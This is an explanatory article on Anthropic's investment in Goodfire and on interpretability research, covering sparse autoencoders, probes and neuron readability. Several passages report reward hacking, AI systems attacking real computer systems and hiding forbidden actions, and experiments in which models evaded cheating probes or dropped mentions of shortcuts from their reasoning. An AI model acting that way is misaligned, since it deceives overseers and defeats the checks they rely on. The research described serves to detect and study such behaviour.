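# Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire: the reasons given and what followed

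## The April 2025 investment and the reasons Anthropic gave

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, announced a $50 million Series A funding round on 17 April 2025. Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million, its first direct investment in another company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic invested because AI models are gaining power faster than people are learning to understand them, and Goodfire's line of research is one of the better hopes of catching up.

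That line of research is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its outputs. Understanding Amodei's case requires some idea of why this is hard.

### Why people cannot simply read a model

A language model such as Claude is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before and outputs one number for each piece of input. Researchers call the numbers that a model computes while processing an input its activations. Someone who runs a model on their own computers can record every activation, but they can't say what the numbers mean, because no programmer gave them a meaning. Training starts with random connection strengths between neurons and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, so that the model gets better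 at predicting the next word. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published a week after the Goodfire announcement, Amodei compares this to growing a plant, because the company sets the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results.

An obvious way to understand a neural network is to take one neuron at a time and see what makes it respond. This worked reasonably well on the image models of the 2010s, where researchers found a neuron that detected cars and could see that it responded to wheels underneath. It mostly fails in language models, where Anthropic's researchers found that a few neurons tracked a single word or concept, but a large majority responded to an incoherent mixture of them.

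The explanation they settled on is superposition: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. A toy case shows the trouble. Take two neurons and three concepts. Suppose "bridge" makes the first neuron output 1 and the second 0, "apology" does the reverse, and "music" makes both output 0.7. A researcher who watches only the first neuron and sees 0.7 can't tell a clear case of music from a faint case of bridge. The two numbers together usually settle it. (A text about both bridges and apologies would give 1 and 1, which looks like a great deal of music, so the scheme relies on most concepts being absent from most texts.)

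A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. There are far too many possible combinations of neurons to check each one for features. Sparse autoencoders made the search practical. These are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be a small fraction of the total.

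### Goodfire and Anthropic's own researchers

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup, and McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Ho had argued for this type of company in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, saying that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits and would bring a different pool of money into safety work. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first funding in August 2024. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round and Menlo Ventures joined it. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit.

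Anthropic already had plenty of interpretability researchers. Its co-founder Chris Olah had worked on the subject at Google and then at OpenAI, and the founders made it a central part of Anthropic from the start. By April 2025 the team could identify features and strengthen them while the model ran. When it strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. The team had also begun to trace circuits, the groups of features through which a model gets from a question to an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In one exercise, a group of staff planted a flaw in a model and other groups looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

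Some people at the two companies also knew each other. Nick Cammarata, who had joined Goodfire by the time of the Series A, had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Olah. McGrath is the first person Amodei thanks for comments on drafts of his essay. Anthropic was itself one of the leaders in the field and already knew the Goodfire team's work well when it invested.

### The round, and what Anthropic's share comes to

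Most of the information about the terms comes from the companies. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Menlo Ventures led the round, and the other investors included Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons. The money was for research and Ember, Goodfire's platform for inspecting and adjusting models.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) confirms this, but calls it Anthropic's first "direct" investment. The $1 million figure is less certain because it comes from the press, and neither Goodfire nor Menlo broke down the $50 million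 by investor when they announced the round.

Menlo's qualifier matters because Anthropic already had an indirect connection to Goodfire. In 2024 Menlo and Anthropic had launched the Anthology Fund, a $100 million programme for startups that build on Anthropic's technology. Anthropic said at the launch that Menlo supplied the money, while the startups got access to Anthropic's products and research along with $25,000 in credits. Goodfire's seed round was one of the fund's first investments, and Goodfire became the first company from the fund to reach a full Series A. Menlo was also a substantial shareholder in Anthropic and, according to press reports in early 2024, was leading an investment of about $750 million in it. Anthropic was therefore following one of its own shareholders into a company that their joint programme had already picked. This was not improper, and Menlo was open about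 the partnership, but it makes the investment rather weak evidence that Anthropic surveyed the field and judged Goodfire the best company in it.

Anthropic's $1 million was 2% of the round. The share of Goodfire it bought depends on the company's valuation, which nobody has properly confirmed. Contrary Research puts the valuation at $200 million without citing a source. If that figure is right, Anthropic bought 0.5% of Goodfire if it includes the new money, or 0.4% if it excludes that money.

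Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, in a Series B led by B Capital at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. If this valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company, and an earlier shareholder who bought none of them kept 88% of its previous percentage. Anthropic's 0.5% stake would then have shrunk to 0.44%, worth about $5.5 million. Under other readings of the two valuations, the stake would be worth between roughly $4.4 million and $6.3 million. Any new shares that Goodfire set aside for staff would lower its value a little.

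These sums are tiny for Anthropic. It raised $3.5 billion the month before the Goodfire deal and listed mechanistic interpretability among the uses for the money. A securities filing that Fortune covered in November 2026 put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, which is nearly $8 million an hour. At the February 2026 price, the whole Goodfire stake is worth less than an hour of that revenue. Even at the price of more than $5 billion reported in The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, the stake would be worth around $20 million.

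It is unclear whether Anthropic bought more shares in 2026. Goodfire did not name it among the Series B investors, though its list ends with "and others". Pillsbury (2026), the law firm that represented Goodfire, listed existing and new investors separately and named Anthropic in neither group. Pillsbury put "and others" at the end of the new investors, where an existing shareholder would not normally belong, so it is slightly more likely that Anthropic did not take part. It would not have been the only earlier investor to do so, since Work-Bench is also on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. Not taking part would not mean that Anthropic had sold its shares, and The Information still described Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed" in November 2026.

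Goodfire would have been funded without Anthropic's 2% contribution. If the investment helped the company in April 2025, it was more likely through Anthropic's name than its money. Menlo presented Anthropic's participation as "a show of conviction", and a banner on Goodfire's *Customer Stories* page advertised $59 million "from Menlo, Lightspeed, Anthropic and other leading investors". The banner listed Anthropic third, although its cheque was probably one of the smaller ones.

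### Amodei's argument

In the announcement, Goodfire quoted Amodei as calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems people can understand and steer, and a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. The quote includes little argument for this view, but *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues for it in four steps.

Amodei argues that many of the risks people worry about are hard to deal with because nobody can see why a model does what it does. His main example is deception, since a model's own answers are poor evidence of whether it deceives people. He compares relying on them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Not being able to see inside models also makes it hard to show that there is a problem at all. In 2025 he saw no solid evidence of models seeking power in realistic conditions, only theoretical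 arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable, and he said he could sympathise with both reactions. Looking inside might settle the matter either way. He also describes more ordinary problems. Developers discover the tricks that get past a model's safeguards only by stumbling on them, and lenders can't use an unexplainable model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

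Amodei then argues that the problem is solvable. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, a routine examination with a high probability of catching a tendency to lie, a drive for power, or a weak safeguard. Developers would use it alongside training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. In a footnote, he warns against training models directly on the scan's results. Given the field's trajectory in early 2025, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years.

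The third step makes the argument urgent. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them while ignorant of how they work. The scan was forecast to arrive between 2030 and 2035, which could be several years after the systems that most need it. Amodei calls this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but he doesn't treat it as all or nothing, since each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more.

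He then argues that if time is short, more researchers should work on the problem, and in more places than Anthropic. He urges academics and independent researchers to join in, especially neuroscientists. He asks governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, and to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies have a lead and can use part of it to get interpretability right. He writes that Anthropic is "doubling down" on interpretability and aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The next sentence is the only one in the essay that bears on Goodfire: "We are also investing in interpretability startups." He uses the plural, though Anthropic had made its first such investment only a week earlier.

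He then says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI should give their existing interpretability teams more resources. He also offers competitors a commercial reason to invest. Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", particularly in industries that pay a premium for explanations, and rivals who want to prevent that should invest too. It is unusual for a chief executive to tell competitors how to reduce his company's advantage, but the advice is consistent with the rest of the essay, because the research would spread even if companies invested out of fear of losing customers.

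Anthropic's commercial motive makes it harder to see the investment purely as support for the field, because Goodfire was after some of the same customers. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who took a seat on Goodfire's board, told Fast Company in *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* that companies can't deploy today's models for some sensitive uses in law and finance because nobody can explain the models' decisions. That is close to the market Amodei describes. Contrary Research lists the leading labs' in-house teams among the main risks to Goodfire's business, and uses Anthropic's 2027 goal as its example. A small stake in a possible competitor or supplier is a cheap hedge for a large company, and that explanation fits the facts about as well as the public-spirited one. Both may be true, and nothing on record favors either.

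The argument that more people should do this work is weakest as a reason for this particular investment. Goodfire would have raised about $49 million without Anthropic. A lab that believed its own essay could have spent far more on outside research, or funded work that venture capital doesn't, such as that of the academic groups whose lack of support Amodei complains about. The investment follows from the argument, but it is too small to show much about how strongly Anthropic believed it.

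### The 2027 goal in late 2026

In December 2026, the deadline is weeks away if "by 2027" means the start of that year, or a year away if it means the end. On the evidence so far, interpretability can't yet reliably detect most model problems, and Anthropic's team has changed its approach.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term project to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team moved much of its effort to work that should help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that older ways of checking a model are becoming less effective. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down,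 and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. Anthropic now uses interpretability to investigate why.

Interpretability is now part of real safety work, which was mostly an aspiration in April 2025. But explaining an incident afterwards is much easier than catching the problem beforehand with a scan, and the team has moved away from the full understanding that seemed the most direct route to such a scan. Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues, describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where the team can measure whether it is helping. Two of the leading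 groups independently scaled back the same ambition, most likely because progress was slower than they had hoped.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers work at METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was light and based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Still, a lab with a scan that reliably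 found most problems would be able to offer much better evidence than Anthropic's report did.

Amodei's view of the race between interpretability and AI capabilities has changed too. In 2025 his main answer was to make interpretability faster. He doubted that AI companies could slow down even if they wanted to, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, also calls for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. His reasons are that AI now speeds up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that had nothing to do with their task. He still considers interpretability important. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, names "how well we can look inside it" as one of the things that decide whether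 people lose control of a model.

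## How Goodfire reads the inside of AI models, and what it has found

Goodfire started with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the method Anthropic had used on Claude 3 Sonnet. It later added methods that work on a model's weights and its training data. In October 2026 one of its researchers argued that the concepts SAEs are meant to separate were mostly never mixed together.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE usually works on one layer of a model. Its input is the list of activations at that layer while the model reads some text, written as a vector x. The SAE turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, which are never negative and mostly zero. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's fixed pattern of activations and adds up the results to get x̂, its attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

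‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to the total feature strength multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

If an SAE has learned the patterns from the earlier toy case, it has (1, 0) for bridge, (0, 1) for apology and (0.7, 0.7) for music. Suppose the activations are (0.7, 0.7) and λ is 0.1. Music at strength 1 rebuilds them exactly, with a penalty of 0.1. Bridge and apology at 0.7 each do too, but with a penalty of 0.14, so the SAE represents the activations as music. A text about both bridges and apologies might have activations (1, 1). Bridge and apology at strength 1 each would be correct, with a penalty of 0.2, but music at strength 1.43 has a penalty of only 0.143, so the SAE wrongly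 represents the text as music.

The penalty also makes SAEs underestimate how strongly features are active. In the first case, the total of error and penalty is lowest with music at about 0.95, slightly below its true strength, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

Researchers typically name a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking what they have in common. Goodfire released SAEs for two of Meta's open Llama models in January 2025, and Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, includes those from the Llama 3.3 70B SAE. Feature 65,339 has the machine-written label "malicious purposes, activities, code, actors". That label would fit both a news report about malware and a request to write it, so someone who wanted to catch only the requests would have to test the feature separately.

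To steer a model, a developer adds a multiple of a feature's pattern to the activations while the model runs. A small multiple changes the tone or topic of the output, while a large one tends to produce nonsense. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that a model trained to work through a question before answering stopped and corrected its course when researchers steered it too hard. They hypothesize that such models learn to backtrack when their reasoning goes wrong, and that heavy steering triggers the same habit. If so, steering may work less well on reasoning models, which are now used for most difficult tasks.

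### From Ember to Silico

Ember made these methods into a product. Developers could look up features in an open model by description, see which ones a text activated, and turn them up or down without training an SAE themselves. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety*, an early interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, describes the plan to turn this research into a product for open-source models. Ember was restricted to open models because it needed the activations, which the companies behind closed models don't release.

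In 2026 Goodfire began to describe its product as a "model design environment", in line with intentional design, its name for using interpretability to shape what a model learns. By late 2026 it was selling Silico on its website, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The product menu no longer listed Ember, which Silico appears to have replaced. The change makes commercial sense, since developers can usually make a chatbot friendlier by writing a better prompt but can't use a prompt to find out what a DNA model has learned.

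### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the best-known negative result on SAEs in March 2025. It tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. Simple classifiers that read the raw activations did better than classifiers that read SAE features, apparently because the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team cut back its work on SAEs, an early step in the shift that Smith and colleagues described that December.

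Despite that result, SAEs could still be useful for exploration, because they may turn up features nobody expected, while a classifier can only look for something a researcher has already thought of. But a feature can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) names this problem after a 2009 neuroscience experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions. This happened because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance. SAEs can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A sensible-looking feature is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it against a random network or uses it to predict something new.

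Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a July 2025 essay by Eric Ho, lists sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among current methods and says that other approaches are promising alternative ways to study the inside of models.

### Splitting the weights

Goodfire's main alternative to SAEs is parameter decomposition. It splits up a model's weights, the fixed connection strengths used in its computations, whereas an SAE describes the activations, which are what the model computes on a given text. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others developed the first version at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and some of them continued the work at Goodfire.

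The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed for any one input. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights are

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where the semicolons separate rows. For the input (1, 1), the full layer outputs (4, 4). The first piece alone also gives (4, 4), and the second gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1) it is the other way round, and the second piece does all the work. So although all four weights are involved every time, the layer has two separate mechanisms, and on either of these inputs a researcher can delete one of them without changing the output. This deletion test is the core of the method. Training looks for a split in which the pieces that seem unnecessary for an input really can go.

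In the 2025 papers that introduced the method, the researchers tested it on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms. This is a good first test because no one knows the correct answer for a real language model. But these networks are far smaller than a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and the search takes a lot of computation. The result also depends on how the researchers define a simple piece, because any set of weights can be split in endless ways.

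### Biology as a test

Researchers can check a biological model's features against what they know about cells and patients, a check that is mostly unavailable for chatbots. Evo 2, a DNA language model from the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained to predict the next letter in about 9 trillion letters of genetic code from across the tree of life. Goodfire trained an SAE on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version and got 32,768 features.

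Arc and Goodfire reported in February 2025 that some of these features matched parts of the genome that biologists had already mapped. Some marked the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others the helices and sheets that proteins fold into. One feature responded to prophages, which are viral DNA sitting in a bacterium's genome, and also to the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria keep as part of their immune defence. The gene-structure features also worked on a stretch of the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. Evo 2 was trained without labels for any of these things, so the matches are good evidence that it had learned real biology and that the SAE could find it. But the comparison was with existing annotations, so it could only confirm known biology.

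In a January 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease, Goodfire examined a model that Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had trained on fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had used the model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it, and Goodfire found that much of the signal the model relied on came from the lengths of the fragments. The two companies presented this as a new class of biomarker. They then built a simpler classifier from fragment lengths and reported that it generalized to a separate group of patients. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, another interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes the work more modestly, as suggesting a new research direction.

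The second patient group is evidence that the result reflects the disease and not only the model, but the result is still far from a diagnostic test. Fragment lengths also depend on how a clinic stores and processes blood, so if patients' samples were handled differently from healthy people's, a classifier could detect the handling instead of the disease. A second group rules this out only if its samples don't share the same flaw. The next step would be to collect blood from new patients under one protocol and see if the signal holds.

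### Tracing behaviour to training data

In its work with Olmo, a family of language models from the non-profit institute Ai2, Goodfire went from studying what a model has learned to tracing which training data taught it. Near the end of training, developers often show a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and train it towards the preferred kind. A dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read and work out their combined effect.

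Goodfire developed a method it calls predictive data debugging, which forecasts, before the full training run, which behaviours a set of preference pairs will strengthen or weaken. It used Olmo because Ai2 publishes the model's preference data, intermediate versions and training recipes, so the researchers could change one part of the training and compare the result with the official model. Preference training had made Olmo more capable in general, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the increased compliance to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. It then tested targeted changes to the data to see if they reduced harmful compliance without losing the gains in capability.

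Developers already measured that problem, so a good benchmark would have caught it. The method also found a problem that nobody would have put in a benchmark. The training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The example is silly, but a method that finds this without anyone looking for it might also find something serious. Only a closed model's developer can use the method on it, because nobody else has the necessary data.

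### Probes that watch for cheating

A probe is much simpler than an SAE. A researcher collects activations from examples with and without some property, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by that direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If cheating examples average (3, 1) and honest ones average (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). New activations of (2.8, 5) score 5.6, close to the cheating average's 6 and far from the honest average's 2. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

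Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies this to reward hacking, where a model uses a shortcut to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers built the direction from simple made-up coding examples. They found that it detected reward hacking well beyond those examples, including cases that another language model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning. They also reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three strong open models and three benchmarks. Those rates are very high partly because they cover behaviour ranging from copying a memorised solution to reasoning about hidden tests, which most people would not consider equally bad.

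To check what the signal meant, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that had hidden information in an image. This supports the view that the signal represents the concept of cheating. But both passages only describe cheating, so a monitor built on this signal could raise an alarm when a model merely reads about cheating or warns a user against it.

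In October 2026 Goodfire presented monitors of this kind for malicious use. It reported that they caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions on Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, and cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $200,000 for having a language model check them. At that price a company could check every exchange, instead of only the sample it could afford to check with a language model.

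The catch rate is harder to judge because its value depends on the number of false alarms. If 100 sessions in every million were malicious, the monitors would catch 93 of them, but if they also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sessions, they would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Even so, a cheap probe could pass the sessions it flags to an expensive language model for checking, and checking 10,000 sessions costs far less than checking a million.

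### Are single neurons readable after all?

The case for SAEs rests on superposition, which is thought to make single neurons unreadable. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Ho, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host said Goodfire had "successfully disentangled" superposition. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the idea at OpenAI, later concluded that the early evidence for it was a mistake.

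Cammarata's 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, revisits InceptionV1, an early image model with a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed hopeless to interpret, but when he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to the way neurons grow in training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would take it for an arbitrary mixture.

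For language models, Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron can output positive or negative numbers, and he counts each sign as a separate half. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the rise comes from better tools and newer models, but some must come from the definition. He says the figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on the cutoff he uses for weak activations.

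*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper co-authored by Cammarata, provided more careful evidence in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text is seldom about the neuron's subject. Predicting how strongly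 a neuron fires on each token is harder, and predictions based on the descriptions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

The 92% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the idea on 23. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models grow faster than the share shrinks, so the number of neurons needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left untouched an expert in its model that handles every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original result.

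Some support came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". They also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Neurons may therefore be readable individually even though the model's knowledge is spread across many of them.

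According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the big picture. He also complained that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

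"Hunch" was a fair description in October, when Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis, but it is less fair after November's experiments. Those experiments don't resolve Hilton's objection. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, has 458,752 neurons of this kind, and a label for each would be something like a dictionary, which isn't enough to understand a book's argument. If a model uses 286,000 neurons to process one token, no person could follow the explanation even if every entry in it were clear. Part of Cammarata's answer is that AI agents can run the experiments at that scale. He also conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

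These results may also depend on which texts were tested. A neuron's description may hold up on ordinary internet text but fail in the rare case that a safety team worries about. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability research began partly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations.

The neurons are already of some use in practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models. Using these neurons to steer behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

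## The dispute over training models with interpretability tools

In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says developers should use the brain scan he hopes for like a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned a task or only memorised the answers. In this comparison, ordinary alignment methods, such as having people grade a model's responses, are the training set. They might teach a model to look well-behaved without being so, and a scan kept out of training could detect this.

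He concludes that developers should be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on the output of interpretability tools, because this "destroys the independence of their signal". He also thinks they should avoid scanning a model many times in one production run and changing the training after each scan. Adjusting the training until a scan finds no problems also selects for models that pass the scan, only more slowly. Neither recommendation is a ban, and both concern production models, so they leave room for research.

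Ten months later, in February 2026, Goodfire made intentional design one of its main research aims. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, argues for using interpretability during training. McGrath writes that developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again without seeing what the model is learning. He wants them to see what each example would teach the model and to control which of those lessons it learns. He called the conflict with Amodei's test-set argument "a real tension". Goodfire was now developing methods that the chief executive of Anthropic, one of its investors, was wary of using in production.

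### How training can spoil a detector

Suppose a developer has a probe that reads a model's activations for signs of cheating, and lowers the model's reward whenever the probe fires. Reinforcement learning then makes behavior that scored well more likely. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating in a way the probe misses, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using coding problems with a loophole that let the model pass without solving them. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. If a detector that is right 90% of the time triggers a 3-point penalty whenever it flags cheating, cheating earns 3.5 points and loses an average of 2.7, for a net of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35%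 of the time, so it earns 1.55 points on average and loses 0.3 to false alarms, for a higher net of 1.25.

If the model finds a form of cheating that the detector catches only half the time, the average penalty drops to 1.5, cheating earns 2 points, and training pushes the model towards it. With these numbers, cheating becomes the better strategy when the catch rate falls below 75%. A detector can therefore catch most cheating and still steer the model towards the kind it misses.

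In the experiments, which used a small model, Qwen3-4B, most runs with a probe penalty still ended in cheating. The model first cheated in ways the probe had detected poorly from the start. Later its activations shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have on the original model. This shift is more worrying because it might also break other interpretability tools without any visible sign in the output. It happened even though the probe affected training only by lowering the reward, which earlier work had suggested would not be enough to cause it. A heavier penalty suppressed more cheating but tended to increase the shift, and at the heaviest setting 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

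One result fits Amodei's warning especially well. Wong and colleagues built a better probe from three earlier runs in the same coding environment. It suppressed cheating, but when they used it in fresh runs, the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. A developer looking only at the model's behaviour would have called this a success and missed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

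The researchers also found some ways to limit the damage. When they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the activations did not shift, although the model still cheated in ways the probe missed. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes did as well as or better than real ones of similar accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

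Other researchers had seen similar problems. In 2025, Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner found that models changed their activations to evade a probe when the probe's score made up most of the reward. For a Stanford student project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe* (2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles. A probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. All of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may be better at evading a probe.

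Google accidentally ran into a version of the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

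That run was small, wasn't part of any production model, and involved text rather than activations. A model can probably leave a word out of its reasoning more easily than it can rearrange its activations, so probes might remain more reliable. The incentive is the same, though. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

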